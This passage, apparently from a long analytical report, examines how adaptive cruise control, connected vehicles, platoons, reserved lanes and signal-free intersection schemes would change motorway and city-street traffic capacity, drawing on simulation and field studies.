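Kittelson's capacity gain is equivalent to cutting the average headway, the time between successive cars, from 1.5 seconds to about 1.13. If only connected cars following other connected cars saved that time, and the cars were in random order, capacity would rise by 1 percent when 20 percent of cars were connected and by 7 percent when half were. A planner who expects half the cars to be connected by some future year should therefore not count on half of the full gain by then.

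When Kittelson removed the communication between cars, capacity dropped considerably. Simulations disagree about how much harm or good unconnected cars do:

- Rossen (2018), in *Autonomous and Cooperative Vehicles & Highway Capacity*, a master's thesis on Dutch motorways, found that capacity on straight sections fell by 5 to 10 percent when every car used ACC. It rose by 10 to just over 20 percent when every car communicated, but only by about 10 percent at an on-ramp.
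- The Virginia Department of Transportation found gains of 28 percent with ACC in every car and 92 percent with CACC.

The two studies' results for ACC probably differ mainly because their simulated cars keep different following gaps. Communication adds capacity in all of these simulations.

A threshold of about 40 percent recurs in this literature. Britain's Department for Transport's *Research on the Impacts of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that, in many studies, close-following groups raise capacity only at roughly that share or above, and that small numbers of unconnected automated cars may reduce it. The US Department of Transportation summarises a CACC model in which capacity starts to improve at 40 percent. The number has no special significance, because, as the half-second example shows, the break-even point is near 40 percent as soon as automated cars follow human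 drivers somewhat more cautiously than people do.

### The gaps that real cars keep

The best measurements of commercial ACC come from Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*. They drove seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers for more than 1,200 miles behind a lead car and fitted a mathematical model to each car's response. The fitted time gaps run from 0.54 to 2.05 seconds. At 25 m/s, the car with the shortest time gap follows 27 metres behind the lead car, farther than it would in a platoon, because the model adds a fixed distance of 13.4 metres for that car.

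With the fixed distances included, and cars 4.5 metres long, the fitted values give these results at 25 m/s:

| | Gap | Vehicles per hour per lane |
|---|---|---|
| ACC, shortest setting | 25 to 33 m | 2,380 to 3,050 |
| Human drivers at capacity | 36 m | 2,200 |
| ACC, longest setting | 49 to 63 m | 1,320 to 1,680 |

The same car can therefore raise or lower a lane's capacity depending on the following gap its driver selects. If everyone chose the longest setting for comfort, capacity would fall by a quarter or more. Korbmacher and colleagues cite a study of eight drivers and four car models in which ACC kept longer headways than human drivers did in saturated traffic.

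Passengers in driverless cars have no such button, so the developers set the gap. *Autonomous Vehicle's Impact on Traffic* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) compared 196 recordings of a Waymo car following a human driver with 1,032 of one human driver following another. The median headway, estimated from fitted curves, was about 3.5 seconds for Waymo and 2.7 for people. Waymo's cars also responded more slowly to the car ahead. Hu and colleagues concluded that the cars gained safety "at the cost of traffic efficiency".

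Both medians are much longer than a motorway headway because most of the recordings come from city streets, where traffic is slower and seldom at capacity. Only 3.5 percent of the segments were on freeways. Waymo's headways were longer in every speed range up to about 74 km/h, but the difference shrank as speed rose. In *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026), by contrast, automated cars follow more closely than people do at medium and high speeds. The evidence that automated cars leave longer gaps is therefore fairly good for slow traffic but weak for motorways.

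The Waymo data that Hu and colleagues used are also old. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (Zhang, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a different part of Waymo's public data from the same period, mostly before 2021. Zhang and colleagues compared it with video of driverless robotaxis that they filmed from a helicopter in Phoenix in January 2023. The newer cars left queues at traffic lights at headways of about two seconds, shorter than any in the older data. There were only seven such cases, but they suggest that Waymo has since made its cars less hesitant. Zhang and colleagues also found that the public data contain too few short headways and abrupt decelerations, partly because Waymo's processing smooths the recorded movements.

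Developers have reasons to be cautious. As Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the robotic uncertainty of fully autonomous traffic*, explain, sensors misjudge distances and brakes and motors do not carry out commands perfectly, so even a sound driving policy carries some risk of collision at short gaps. A crash also blocks the lane. They therefore define an expected capacity

s = (1 − λ) × s₊

where s₊ is the flow in normal operation and λ is the share of time during which a collision blocks the lane. If shorter gaps raised s₊ from 3,000 to 3,300 vehicles an hour but λ from 1 to 11 percent, expected capacity would fall slightly. No law requires a developer to keep traffic moving, Li and colleagues note, while the public is quick to worry about collisions. Cars that drive more slowly and leave more room than the rest of the traffic can become moving bottlenecks.

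Other drivers take some of that room. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) found 706 cases in Waymo's public data of a driver cutting in front of a Waymo car, and 3,172 of a driver cutting in front of another human. The median gap left to the car behind was 7.6 metres for Waymo cars and 9.6 metres for human drivers, and the difference was almost as large at similar speeds. Drivers may be exploiting a car they expect to yield, or they may trust its brakes. However, the most extreme cut-ins, at less than 5 metres, were rarer in front of Waymo cars. The data come from the same pre-2021 recordings that Zhang and colleagues warn about, so today's figures may differ.

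After a cut-in, the Waymo car typically slowed by 2.4 km/h over the next two seconds, while a human driver slowed by 1.4 km/h. Either slowdown is trivial for the driver directly behind, but its effect 20 cars further back depends on how each car responds to the one in front of it.

### Whether a disturbance grows or fades

A line of cars is string stable if a small change in speed shrinks as it passes from car to car. If each driver brakes a little harder than the driver in front, the line is string unstable, and light braking by one driver can grow into a standing jam with no visible cause.

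The condition for stability follows from how a car responds to small changes. In steady traffic, a car's acceleration after a disturbance is roughly

acceleration = a × (extra gap) + b × (own extra speed) + c × (extra speed of the car in front)

Here a is positive, because a car speeds up when its gap is too long, and b is negative, because it slows down when it is going too fast. If the speed of the car in front swings up and down with angular frequency ω, the follower's speed swings too, and the sizes of the two swings are related by

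(follower's swing / leader's swing)² = (a² + c²ω²) / ((a − ω²)² + b²ω²)

The disturbance does not grow if this ratio is at most 1. Multiplying out turns that into c² ≤ b² − 2a + ω². Slow waves, with ω close to zero, are the hardest to suppress. A line of cars that can cope with those can cope with every frequency, so the condition is the one that Korbmacher and colleagues give:

b² − c² ≥ 2a

Gunter and colleagues model an ACC car as one that corrects errors in its gap with strength k₁ and differences in speed with strength k₂, while aiming for a time gap T. If delays in its sensors are left out, the condition becomes

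k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2

A longer time gap therefore helps, as does a stronger response to differences in speed. For the seven cars that Gunter and colleagues tested, the left side is between 0.3 and 0.9 at both the shortest and the longest settings, far below 2. Their own analysis, which includes the delays, also found that every car was string unstable at both settings.

They then put seven identical cars in a line behind a lead car, all with ACC at its shortest setting. The lead car slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each car behind it slowed more than the one before, and the last fell below 25 mph, where its ACC switched off and returned control to the driver. The drop in speed had grown from 6 mph to more than 25 mph, an increase of roughly 23 percent at each car.

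European tests also cast doubt on the string stability of commercial ACC. *openACC* (Makridis, Mattas and colleagues, 2020) presents data from experiments with 16 vehicles, 11 of them with commercial ACC. In one of the experiments, at a Swedish test track, ACC cars took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to respond, according to Korbmacher and colleagues. An attentive driver responds faster. The openACC data also showed that the systems were more stable at long gap settings than at short ones.

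A car with typical fitted values (k₁ of 0.05 and k₂ of 0.3) would need a time gap of about 2.7 seconds to be stable, and a lane full of such cars would carry only about 1,200 vehicles an hour. To be stable at a time gap of one second, the car would have to respond to differences in speed about three times as strongly as any of the seven did. That would make the ride jerkier, and Korbmacher and colleagues conclude that manufacturers have put comfort first.

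ACC could still be an improvement, because human drivers are unstable too. In a Japanese experiment in 2008, 22 people started evenly spaced and drove around a circular track, and a jam formed with no external cause. Gunter and colleagues caution that commercial ACC may amplify disturbances less than people do, but they did not test this. An earlier study of a 2015 electric car, *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019), found that a moderately long line of unstable ACC cars could still damp some disturbances. Hu and colleagues found string-unstable behaviour in a smaller proportion of Waymo's driving than of human driving, as expected from Waymo's longer gaps.

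Communication largely removes the conflict, because connected cars respond sooner. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a test of four cars that were unstable with ACC and stable with CACC. Receiving data only from the car directly ahead already improves stability substantially, but this again requires two connected cars in a row. Keeping cars in a row is difficult on public roads. When Dutch researchers drove seven ACC cars in a line for almost 500 kilometres, other drivers kept cutting in, and lines of more than three or four cars became too unstable.

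### Smoothing stop-and-go waves

A single well-programmed car can smooth the traffic behind it without radio contact with other cars. If the car in front alternates between ten seconds at 36 km/h and ten seconds at a standstill, a follower that holds a steady 18 km/h covers the same 100 metres every 20 seconds. The gap between them grows by 50 metres while the leader moves and shrinks by 50 metres while it is stopped. The cars behind the follower can then also hold 18 km/h.

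Stern and colleagues tried this in 2018 with 21 cars on a circular track, as Korbmacher and colleagues recount. Stop-and-go waves appeared when people were driving, but largely disappeared when one car, about 5 percent of the traffic, switched to automatic control with a long time gap. This is consistent with the tests of commercial ACC, because the controlled car was meant to absorb waves and left plenty of room to do so, while the commercial systems follow more closely and pass the waves on.

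The CIRCLES project tested the idea on a busy motorway near Nashville, with 100 specially equipped cars in ordinary traffic. Korbmacher and colleagues report that one of its controllers, which had learned to drive by trial and error in simulation, improved traffic flow and reduced stop-and-go waves. A motorway is a harder test than a ring, which has only one lane, so nobody can move into the 50 metres that the smoothing car leaves open.

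Smoother traffic saves fuel, because a car that brakes loses energy that its engine must then supply again. It also makes rear-end crashes less likely. In the example, however, it does not add capacity. The smooth car and the stop-and-go car cover the same distance in the same time, so the same number of cars pass each hour.

Smoothing traffic can raise flow by preventing a jam and the capacity drop that comes with it, which was 4 to 12 percent in the German studies. This gain is useful and could come decades before platoons do, but it only preserves capacity that the road already had.

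Measuring how automated cars affect capacity on a real motorway would be difficult, because capacity varies so much from day to day. Researchers who recorded one breakdown a day would need well over a hundred days with the automated cars, and as many without them, to detect a gain of 2 percent on three lanes, or about 130 vehicles an hour.

### Lanes reserved for automated cars

If connected cars increase capacity only when they follow one another, an obvious remedy is to give them their own lane. Lazar and colleagues prove that, in their model, spreading automated and human-driven cars evenly across all lanes gives the lowest total capacity of any arrangement. The best arrangement has at most one mixed lane, with every other lane reserved for one type of car.

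But a reserved lane wastes space if there are too few cars to fill it. On a three-lane motorway with the headways used above, the two ordinary lanes together carry 4,400 human-driven cars an hour, and the reserved lane can carry up to 4,190 connected cars. The table shows the total number of vehicles the motorway could carry an hour, compared with 6,600 today.

| Connected share | Random mix in all lanes | One lane reserved | Connected cars gathered, people may fill the rest |
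|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6,730 | 5,500 | 6,960 |
| 33% | 6,970 | 6,600 | 7,550 |
| 40% | 7,140 | 7,330 | 7,950 |
| 50% | 7,490 | 8,370 | 8,590 |

Reserving one of a motorway's three lanes for connected cars lowers its capacity below today's level if those cars make up less than a third of traffic. At 20 percent, the motorway would lose a sixth of its capacity, with human drivers queuing in two lanes while the reserved lane was nearly three-quarters empty. Reserving a lane starts to give more capacity than letting the cars mix randomly at about 38 percent. The reserved lane is full at about 49 percent, and beyond that, connected cars must be allowed to use the other lanes as well.

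These thresholds depend on the number of lanes. On a two-lane motorway, the reserved lane would have to attract half of all traffic just to match today's capacity, compared with a fifth on a five-lane motorway. The thresholds also don't include the disruption caused when cars enter from a ramp on the right and cross human-driven traffic to reach a reserved lane on the left.

*Autonomous vehicles in mixed motorway traffic*, a Danish study from 2021, gives a more favourable result for reserved lanes. It compared three mixed lanes with two ordinary lanes and one reserved lane, at an automated share of 33 percent. The reserved lane tripled the consumer surplus, meaning the benefit to travellers beyond what their trips cost them. In the table, a reserved lane at that share only matches today's capacity. The study measured a different quantity and simulated the cars' movements in detail, so its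 result probably includes benefits, such as steadier speeds, that simple headway calculations leave out.

A less restrictive policy for the early years, shown in the last column of the table, could be to gather connected cars in one lane while still letting human drivers use whatever space is left. Even when only 20 percent of cars are connected, this raises capacity by 5 percent, compared with 2 percent for a random mix. It requires no new barriers or enforcement, only software that keeps connected cars in a particular lane where possible. The gain would be smaller if human drivers kept cutting in between the connected cars.

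A city could convert an existing motorway carpool lane into a lane for connected cars. Xiao, Wang and van Arem (2020), in *Traffic Flow Impacts of Converting an HOV Lane*, studied such a conversion because cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) brings only marginal benefits while few cars have it. The conversion takes no space from solo drivers, but it takes the lane from carpoolers, who use the road most efficiently. If carpools average two people per car and connected cars 1.5, the converted lane has to carry a third more cars to move as many people as before.

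## How much traffic a city intersection can pass

A motorway lane full of connected cars eventually empties onto streets with traffic lights. Traffic from different directions shares the same space at each intersection, so each stream has to stop while the others cross.

### The capacity formula

Traffic engineers group the lanes at an intersection by movement, such as straight on or left, and add up what each group can pass. The *Highway Capacity Manual* gives the formula

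capacity = sum over all lane groups of s × (g / T)

where s is the saturation flow of the group, g is its usable green time in each cycle of the lights, and T is the length of the cycle.

Lioris, Pedarsani and colleagues (2017), in *Platoons of connected vehicles can double throughput in urban roads*, calculate the capacity of an ordinary crossroads with four approaches, each with one lane for going straight and one for turning left. At the Highway Capacity Manual's standard rate of 1,900 cars an hour per lane, the eight lanes could pass 15,200 cars an hour if every light stayed green. But only two of the eight movements can safely cross at the same time, so each has a green light for at most a quarter of the cycle, and the intersection passes 8 × 1,900 × 0.25 = 3,800 cars an hour. Shorter gaps between cars on the road between intersections would not change that number.

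The true figure is even lower, because every change of the lights wastes a few seconds while one stream clears and the next gets moving. If each of four phases loses 4 seconds, a two-minute cycle has 104 usable seconds and the intersection passes about 3,290 cars an hour. A one-minute cycle has 44 usable seconds, which reduces the flow to about 2,790. Longer cycles pass more cars, but longer queues build up during each red light.

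Automation could raise s by letting cars cross the stop line at shorter headways. It could also remove the signal phases, so that cars from different directions cross through gaps in each other's traffic.

### Queued cars that start together

Each driver in a queue waits for the car in front to move before setting off. Lioris and colleagues propose that cars with ACC or CACC start together when the light turns green and cross as a platoon. Drivers would need to switch the system on only while they wait at the light, which is easier than forming a platoon at motorway speed.

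Magnetic sensors in the road at an intersection in Santa Clarita, California, recorded 12 cars crossing from a single lane during one 50-second green light. The first car took 3.47 seconds to enter the intersection, and the first five took 14.16 seconds in total, a rate of 1,272 cars an hour. If all 12 had crossed at 72 km/h, 0.75 seconds apart, the rate would have been 4,800 cars an hour, or 3.8 times as high.

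The comparison is biased towards the platoon, because the measured cars started from a standstill and the platoon's cars are assumed to be already at full speed. A car that accelerates from a standstill to 72 km/h at 2 m/s² loses 5 seconds compared with one already travelling at that speed. A platoon starting from a standstill would therefore get about 33 cars across in a 30-second green instead of 40, which is still twice the 16 that could cross at the manual's rate.

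Keeping a safe following distance reduces the gain further. At 72 km/h, a headway of 0.75 seconds leaves a gap of less than 11 metres. The car in the earlier motorway example, with a half-second response and somewhat weaker brakes than its leader, would need about 18.3 metres to be safe on its own. That longer gap, plus the length of the car, allows a saturation flow of about 3,150 cars an hour, roughly two thirds more than the manual's figure. As on the motorway, higher rates require either coordinated braking or accepting some risk of a collision.

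Today's driverless cars start more slowly than this. Waymo's cars in the Phoenix recordings had two-second headways, which correspond to 1,800 cars an hour, slightly below the manual's figure for human drivers.

An automated vehicle can slow traffic on a street. Roy, Nahmias-Biran and Hasan (2023), in *Impact of an Autonomous Shuttle Service on Urban Road Capacity*, recorded the movements of an automated shuttle in Orlando, Florida, and reproduced them in a simulation. The simulated shuttle reacted in a tenth of a second but travelled at only 15 km/h, so it delayed other traffic more as the service ran more often. The real shuttle sometimes made unscheduled stops to let the vehicles queued behind it pass.

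Human drivers in the queue also break up the platoon. Lioris and colleagues calculate that if people drive the second and fifth of the 12 cars, those two and the cars directly behind them keep headways of 2 seconds, which raises the average from 0.75 to 1.2 seconds. The flow is then 67 percent higher than with human drivers only. It would be 167 percent higher if all 12 cars were automated, so the two human drivers remove 60 percent of the gain.

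Lioris and colleagues also simulated a network of 16 intersections near Los Angeles. They multiplied every saturation flow by up to three and increased demand by the same factor, from 14,350 cars an hour to about 43,300, without changing the timing of the lights. The network could still handle the traffic. The average number of queuing cars tripled, from 197 to 586, but cars also left the queues three times as fast. As a result, the average delay at the intersection they examined most closely hardly changed, going from 15.7 seconds to 14.4, excluding right turns.

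This result follows almost directly from the assumptions. The simulation assumes that every car has the equipment, and it takes the higher saturation flow as an input without testing whether the cars could achieve it. It also uses "point queues", which take up no road and so can never reach back to the previous intersection. The simulation shows that a network could make use of a faster start at the lights if there is room for the queues.

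Askari, Farias and colleagues (2018) dropped several of these assumptions in *Effect of Adaptive and Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control on Throughput*. They simulated each car's acceleration and mixed equipped cars with ordinary ones. Human drivers kept a time gap of 2.05 seconds, ACC cars 1.1 seconds, and CACC cars 0.8 seconds when following another CACC car. With CACC in half the cars, an intersection passed 24 to 44 percent more traffic, depending on the distance to the next intersection.

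They then modelled 6.4 kilometres of a main road in Arcadia, California, with 13 sets of lights. Demand stayed the same throughout, so the results show time saved rather than extra cars carried:

| Equipped share | Average trip, ACC | Average trip, CACC |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 653 s | 653 s |
| 25% | 631 s | 629 s |
| 50% | 583 s | 575 s |
| 75% | 567 s | 550 s |

Most of the saving does not require a radio link, because an ACC car keeps its short gap behind any vehicle. Human drivers' trip times also fell by 11 percent, to 583 seconds, when three quarters of the cars had CACC.

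The gains in flow look larger because the simulated human drivers leave gaps that allow only 1,440 cars an hour per lane, compared with the manual's 1,900. A lane with only ACC cars gains 67 percent over the simulated baseline and one with only CACC cars gains 108 percent, but the gains over the manual's figure are 26 and 58 percent. The ACC gap of 1.1 seconds is also at the short end of what commercial systems offer.

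Other estimates for city streets are in the same range or lower. In *On Urban Traffic Flow Benefits of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Mavromatis, Tassi and colleagues (2020) cite Friedrich's figure of 40 percent for a single intersection. They also cite a simulation by other researchers that gave 16 percent on an artificial street grid with only automated cars and 25 percent on a small real network.

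### Intersections without traffic lights

If every car can keep to a precise schedule, cars from different directions can cross almost at the same time, each using a piece of the intersection that is free at that moment. Dresner and Stone, in *Multiagent Traffic Management*, proposed a system of reservations for this. Dresner and Stone (2008), in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, developed it in detail. A crossing works as follows:

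1. The approaching car sends a request by radio to a controller at the intersection. It gives its arrival time, speed, lane, intended turn, size, and ability to accelerate and brake.
2. The controller treats the intersection as a grid of tiles. It simulates the car's path and notes which tiles the car would occupy at each moment.
3. If another car has already reserved one of those tiles for the same moment, the controller rejects the request. Otherwise it reserves the tiles and sends a confirmation that tells the car how to accelerate as it crosses.
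4. A rejected car slows down and asks again. No car may enter without a confirmation.
5. Once across, the car reports that it has finished, and the controller deletes the reservation.

The controller serves requests in the order they arrive, except that after rejecting a car, it also rejects requests from cars further back, using estimates of each car's distance from the intersection. This rule was added because, in early tests, cars at the back of a queue reserved tiles that the front car needed, so the front car could not move and blocked them all.

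Dresner and Stone simulated an intersection with three lanes in each direction and a speed limit of 90 km/h. It never added more than a second to the average trip, apart from the unavoidable slowing for turns. They estimated that the scheme could handle at most about five cars a second, or 18,000 an hour. Traffic lights that gave each approach a quarter of the cycle would pass at most 5,700 cars an hour from the same 12 lanes.

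A lost radio message costs only time, because a car that receives no confirmation does not enter. A breakdown inside the intersection is far more dangerous. Cars cross so close together that their sensors would constantly report imminent collisions, so the simulated cars ignore one another while they cross. Dresner and Stone tested what happens when one car suddenly stops dead in a busy intersection with six lanes in each direction:

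| Response to the stopped car | Average number of cars crashed |
|---|---|
| None | 90.9 |
| Controller grants no more reservations | 3.2 |
| Controller also broadcasts an alarm, and every car receives it | 1.8 |

These figures assume that the controller detects the problem immediately. If detection takes 5 seconds, the alarm does little good. *An Unmanaged Intersection Protocol and Improved Intersection Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* notes that the original scheme also assumes that every intersection has the necessary equipment and that no catastrophic breakdowns occur. It proposes that cars at quieter intersections could coordinate their crossing order with each other, without roadside equipment.

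Human drivers cannot reserve tiles, so Dresner and Stone keep traffic lights for them. An automated car may cross on red if it can get a reservation that avoids the lanes with a green light. This reduces delays only modestly while many people still drive, because the green lanes take up most of the intersection. Delays fall much further once fewer than about 10 percent of cars have human drivers and the lights can turn green for one lane at a time. In light traffic, the remaining human drivers then wait longer than they would at ordinary lights, so a city that made this change would slow down people who could not afford a new car.

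### Crossing without lanes

The most ambitious schemes also remove the lane markings. A lane is typically more than 3 metres wide and a car less than 2, so cars that steer precisely could use the space left over. Amouzadi, Olawumi and Dizqah (2022), in *Capacity Analysis of Intersections*, calculated that an intersection without lanes or lights could pass 16,543 automated cars an hour. The same intersection with lights and human drivers passed 2,726 or 2,227, depending on how the lights were set. They report gains of 607 and 743 percent, but the automated intersection passes 6.07 or 7.43 times as many cars, so the gains are actually 507 and 643 percent.

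This sevenfold figure comes from a single simulated burst of traffic. Amouzadi and colleagues added cars until the cars could no longer all cross without a collision, which gave a maximum of 21. According to their formula, those 21 cars crossed in about 4.6 seconds, and the researchers scaled that rate up to an hour. To sustain it, each of the four approaches would have to supply a car every 0.87 seconds, and the roads leaving the intersection would have to carry them all away. The simulation let cars reach 90 km/h and pass within 10 centimetres of one another. It also had one central computer plan every path, and it included no breakdowns or pedestrians.

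Malcolm and Bogenberger (2026), in *On the Capacity of Future Lane-Free Urban Infrastructure*, find a much smaller gain under conditions closer to those of a city street. Their cars travel at up to 30 km/h and keep at least a second between cars on conflicting paths, although they too may pass side by side with only 10 centimetres to spare. The paper compares two control programs with an ordinary three-lane street about 9.6 metres wide with traffic lights. One program matched the ordinary street's capacity with a width of 6 metres, a saving of 38 percent, and the other with just over 7 metres, a saving of about 25 percent. Each metre of street width therefore passes between a third and 60 percent more cars.

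Streets without lanes have another advantage when most of the traffic goes one way, as in a morning rush hour. On an ordinary street, the lanes in the other direction are half empty. One of Malcolm and Bogenberger's programs let cars use any part of the road, including the left side. With streets 10 metres wide, the intersection's capacity hardly changed even when all the traffic on each street came from one end.

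The schemes make different demands on the cars and the radio links:

| Scheme | Radio link | Failures | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lioris and colleagues, platoons at lights | Allows the shortest headways | None in the simulation | None in the simulation |
| Askari and colleagues, platoons at lights | Only CACC cars need it | None in the simulation | Any share |
| Dresner and Stone, reservations | Every automated car needs it; lost messages cause delay | Tests with stopped cars and missed alarms | Possible, with lights |
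| Amouzadi and colleagues, no lanes | Every car needs it | None in the simulation | None |
| Malcolm and Bogenberger, no lanes | Every car needs it | None in the simulation | None |

Platoons at traffic lights are the only one of these ideas that a city could introduce gradually with little new equipment. Failures are also less severe, because if the radio link is lost, a CACC car can fall back on its own sensors and leave a longer gap, and the lights still keep crossing streams of traffic apart.

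### People on foot and on bicycles

Someone walking at 1.2 metres a second needs about 12 seconds to cross a street 15 metres wide. When cars arrive from every direction a second apart, there is never a 12-second gap, so the controller has to stop the cars. At ordinary lights, people often cross alongside traffic going the same way, which takes less time from cars than a separate pedestrian phase does. But turning cars must then give way to people on the crossing, and a platoon that has to give way loses its short headways.

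A separate pedestrian phase reduces the capacity for cars in proportion to the time it takes. If pedestrians get 20 seconds of an 80-second cycle, cars lose a quarter of their capacity. That phase holds up 21 cars on two lanes if each lane can pass 1,900 cars an hour, and 53 if each can pass 4,800. A city that speeds up its intersections for cars will therefore face more pressure to cut pedestrian time.

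Malcolm and Bogenberger left pedestrians and cyclists out of their simulations but explain how to include them by alternating two phases. In the first, the controller directs automated cars from all directions through the intersection. In the second, the cars stop while pedestrians and cyclists cross from all directions and avoid one another on their own, as cyclists already do at some Dutch intersections. If the car phase is long enough, cars flow as well during it as they would without pedestrians and cyclists, so the intersection's capacity for cars is the car-only figure multiplied by the car phase's share of the cycle.

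This can cancel the whole gain from removing the lanes. If people at the ordinary lights can cross alongside the traffic, a street that passes 60 percent more cars per metre of width loses its advantage once cars get less than about 63 percent of the cycle. For the other control program, which gains a third, the break-even point is 75 percent.

Dresner and Stone suggest push buttons that would reserve enough time for a person to cross, but did not simulate this. In *Handling Pedestrian Uncertainty in Coordinating Autonomous Vehicles at Signal-Free Intersections*, Tzortzoglou and Malikopoulos (2025) consider someone who steps into the road unexpectedly. A car that detects the person switches to an emergency mode that keeps it out of the area around them, and the system plans new paths for all the other cars. This could prevent a collision, but it doesn't give people a regular turn to cross,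 and in a busy city centre the emergency mode would be on almost all the time.

Siffels, Önür and Dabiri (2026) cover cyclists most fully, in *Towards Mode-Balanced Intersection Control*. Their system sets the lights, plans the path of every automated car and advises cyclists how fast to ride so that they arrive on green. They simulated an intersection where the busiest car and bicycle movements needed green at different times, and compared their system with fixed-time lights, optimising the cars' paths in both cases. Even without the speed advice, their system cut average travel times by 13.6 percent for cars and 12.3 percent for cyclists.

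A planner can shift the balance between cyclists and cars by changing the weight the program gives to cyclists' waiting time relative to cars' travel time. With equal weights, the average car took 32.5 seconds and the average cyclist 58.4. When the cyclists' weight was ten times the cars', the averages were 35.4 seconds for cars and 55.1 for cyclists. Both groups did better than under the fixed lights at every setting Siffels and colleagues tried, so much of the gain came from adjusting the lights to actual traffic.

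In the simulation, the speed advice cut cyclists' average wait from 8.3 seconds to 1.6 with the sign 110 metres before the light. Their trips were less than a second shorter, because they rode more slowly instead of stopping. When only half followed the advice, the average wait still fell by 44 percent. The simulated intersection had no pedestrians and only automated cars, every cyclist stopped at red, and the roads beyond the intersection were always clear.

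### Queues that block the intersection behind

The road beyond a real intersection is often not clear. A lane 80 metres long between two sets of lights holds about 12 cars at 6.5 metres each. If the far light is red, cars arriving at 1,900 an hour fill the lane in 23 seconds; at 4,800 an hour, they fill it in 9. After that, the cars behind either wait at a green light or stop in the intersection and block the cross street.

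An example from Lioris and colleagues, converted here to minutes, shows how this limits the benefit of platoons. A road has room for 20 cars, 10 arrive every minute, and the light at the end is red for a minute and then green for a minute. At the end of each red, 10 cars are waiting, so the road is half full. If both the arrivals and the saturation flow triple, the road fills after 40 seconds of red, and the next 10 cars cannot get in. The road then carries 25 cars a minute instead of the 30 that arrive. Lioris and colleagues put this at 55 percent of the maximum, which is the 45 cars a minute that the light could pass if the queue had unlimited room.

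The proposed remedy is to change the lights more often. With 20 seconds of red and 20 of green, the queue never exceeds 10 cars and capacity triples. But at the four-phase intersection described earlier, which loses 4 seconds at each change, cutting the cycle from 120 seconds to 40 reduces the usable green from 87 percent of the time to 60. Tripling the saturation flow then only doubles the capacity. Each phase also has just 6 seconds of green, in which a pedestrian walks about 7 metres.

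Engineers can instead time successive lights so that a platoon gets one green after another without stopping on a short block. This "green wave" works well in one direction along one street. It is much harder to arrange in both directions at once, or on a grid where the cross streets need green waves too.

A queue at one light can slow traffic through the previous intersection before the queue reaches back that far. Askari and colleagues simulated human-driven cars leaving one light with another light at red 300 metres ahead. The road between them had room for 33 cars, more than the first light could send in a minute, yet the number of cars passing the first light in that minute fell from 23 to 21. Cars further ahead were already braking, and the slowdown spread back through the line.

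A city's layout therefore affects how much it can gain from automation. Mavromatis and colleagues simulated traffic on about 165 kilometres of road in each of Manhattan, London, Paris, Berlin and Rome. They compared human drivers with automated cars, which kept headways of 0.5 seconds, and connected cars, which kept headways of 0.1 seconds. As traffic increased, the connected cars eased congestion considerably in Paris, Berlin and Rome. The benefit was smaller in London, where the simulated area had 5,879 junctions, and smallest in Manhattan, which had 292 sets of traffic lights.

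In London, automated cars without a connection travelled at about the same average speed as human drivers, despite headways less than a third as long. The connected cars, unlike the rest, could also change their route every second to avoid jams. Much of their advantage probably came from this better navigation, which a human driver with a phone can partly match. When Mavromatis and colleagues made the connection less reliable in Berlin, the cars kept their short headways and lost only the ability to change route, so they did not test whether such headways are safe when the radio fails. The simulation had no pedestrians.

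Intersections also limit how much a city gains from extra freeway capacity. The American transport consultancy Fehr & Peers, in *Assessing the Effects of Autonomous Vehicles on Freeway Operations*, simulated two networks of freeways, ramps and city intersections with a growing share of automated cars. Delays fell and speeds rose as the share increased to 30 percent, but the improvement levelled off at around 60 percent. The capacity of a freeway lane kept growing roughly in line with the automated share, from about 2,350 cars an hour with none to about 3,200 when every car was automated. But the networks could not use the extra capacity because the intersections on the connecting streets had become the limit.

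The 60 percent mark is specific to those two networks. Where the intersections at the ends of the exit ramps are already full at rush hour, the gains would stop sooner, and any extra cars from the freeway would queue on the ramps and eventually back onto the freeway.

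## How much street space a car needs, and how speed changes it

Cities can rarely widen their streets, so Alain Bertaud, an urban planner at New York University, treats traffic as a question of land. In *Transport is Mostly a Real Estate Problem*, he estimates that a parked car takes up 14 square metres of street, a car moving at 15 km/h takes up 40, and one moving at 30 km/h takes up 65.

### The space around a moving car

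The area a moving car takes up is the length of road it needs multiplied by the width of its lane:

space = lane width × (car length + speed × time gap)

Assuming a car 4.5 metres long, a lane 3.1 metres wide and a gap of two seconds between cars reproduces all three of Bertaud's figures. At 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres a second, the gap is 16.7 metres long. The car and the gap together take up 21.2 metres of lane, or about 65 square metres. More than three quarters of that area is the gap, which automation could shorten.

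Narrower vehicles would save space too. In *Traffic Congestion & Capacity* (2010), Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, predicts that many people will cross cities in one-seat vehicles. The vehicles he describes are about 3 metres long and 1.2 metres wide, so two fit side by side in a lane. The table compares them at 30 km/h with ordinary cars travelling at the same speed and carrying 1.5 people on average.

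| Vehicle | Time gap | Space per vehicle | Vehicles per hour per lane | People per hour per lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | 2 s | 66 m² | 1,420 | 2,130 |
| Ordinary car | 0.5 s | 27 m² | 3,460 | 5,190 |
| One-seat vehicle, two abreast | 2 s | 30 m² | 3,050 | 3,050 |
| One-seat vehicle, two abreast | 0.5 s | 11 m² | 8,370 | 8,370 |

These flows are for a lane without traffic lights, and a light that is green half the time would roughly halve them.

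The shorter gap alone raises the number of people by 144 percent. The narrow vehicle alone raises it by only 43 percent, because twice as many vehicles fit in the lane but each carries one person instead of 1.5. Marron Institute's *Are Personal Mobility & Green Transport Compatible?* predicts that self-driving technology and the Toyota i-Road, a three-wheeler about as narrow as a scooter, would together multiply road capacity by five. In the table, the two changes together allow almost six times as many vehicles but only about four times as many people.

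A half-second gap is less risky in a city than on a motorway. At 30 km/h it leaves 4.2 metres between cars, while the car with the weaker brakes in the earlier safety example needs 5.6 metres to be safe without coordinated braking. A lane with 5.6-metre gaps still carries 2,970 ordinary cars an hour, so most of the capacity gain does not depend on coordination.

### Why faster traffic takes more space but can still carry more cars

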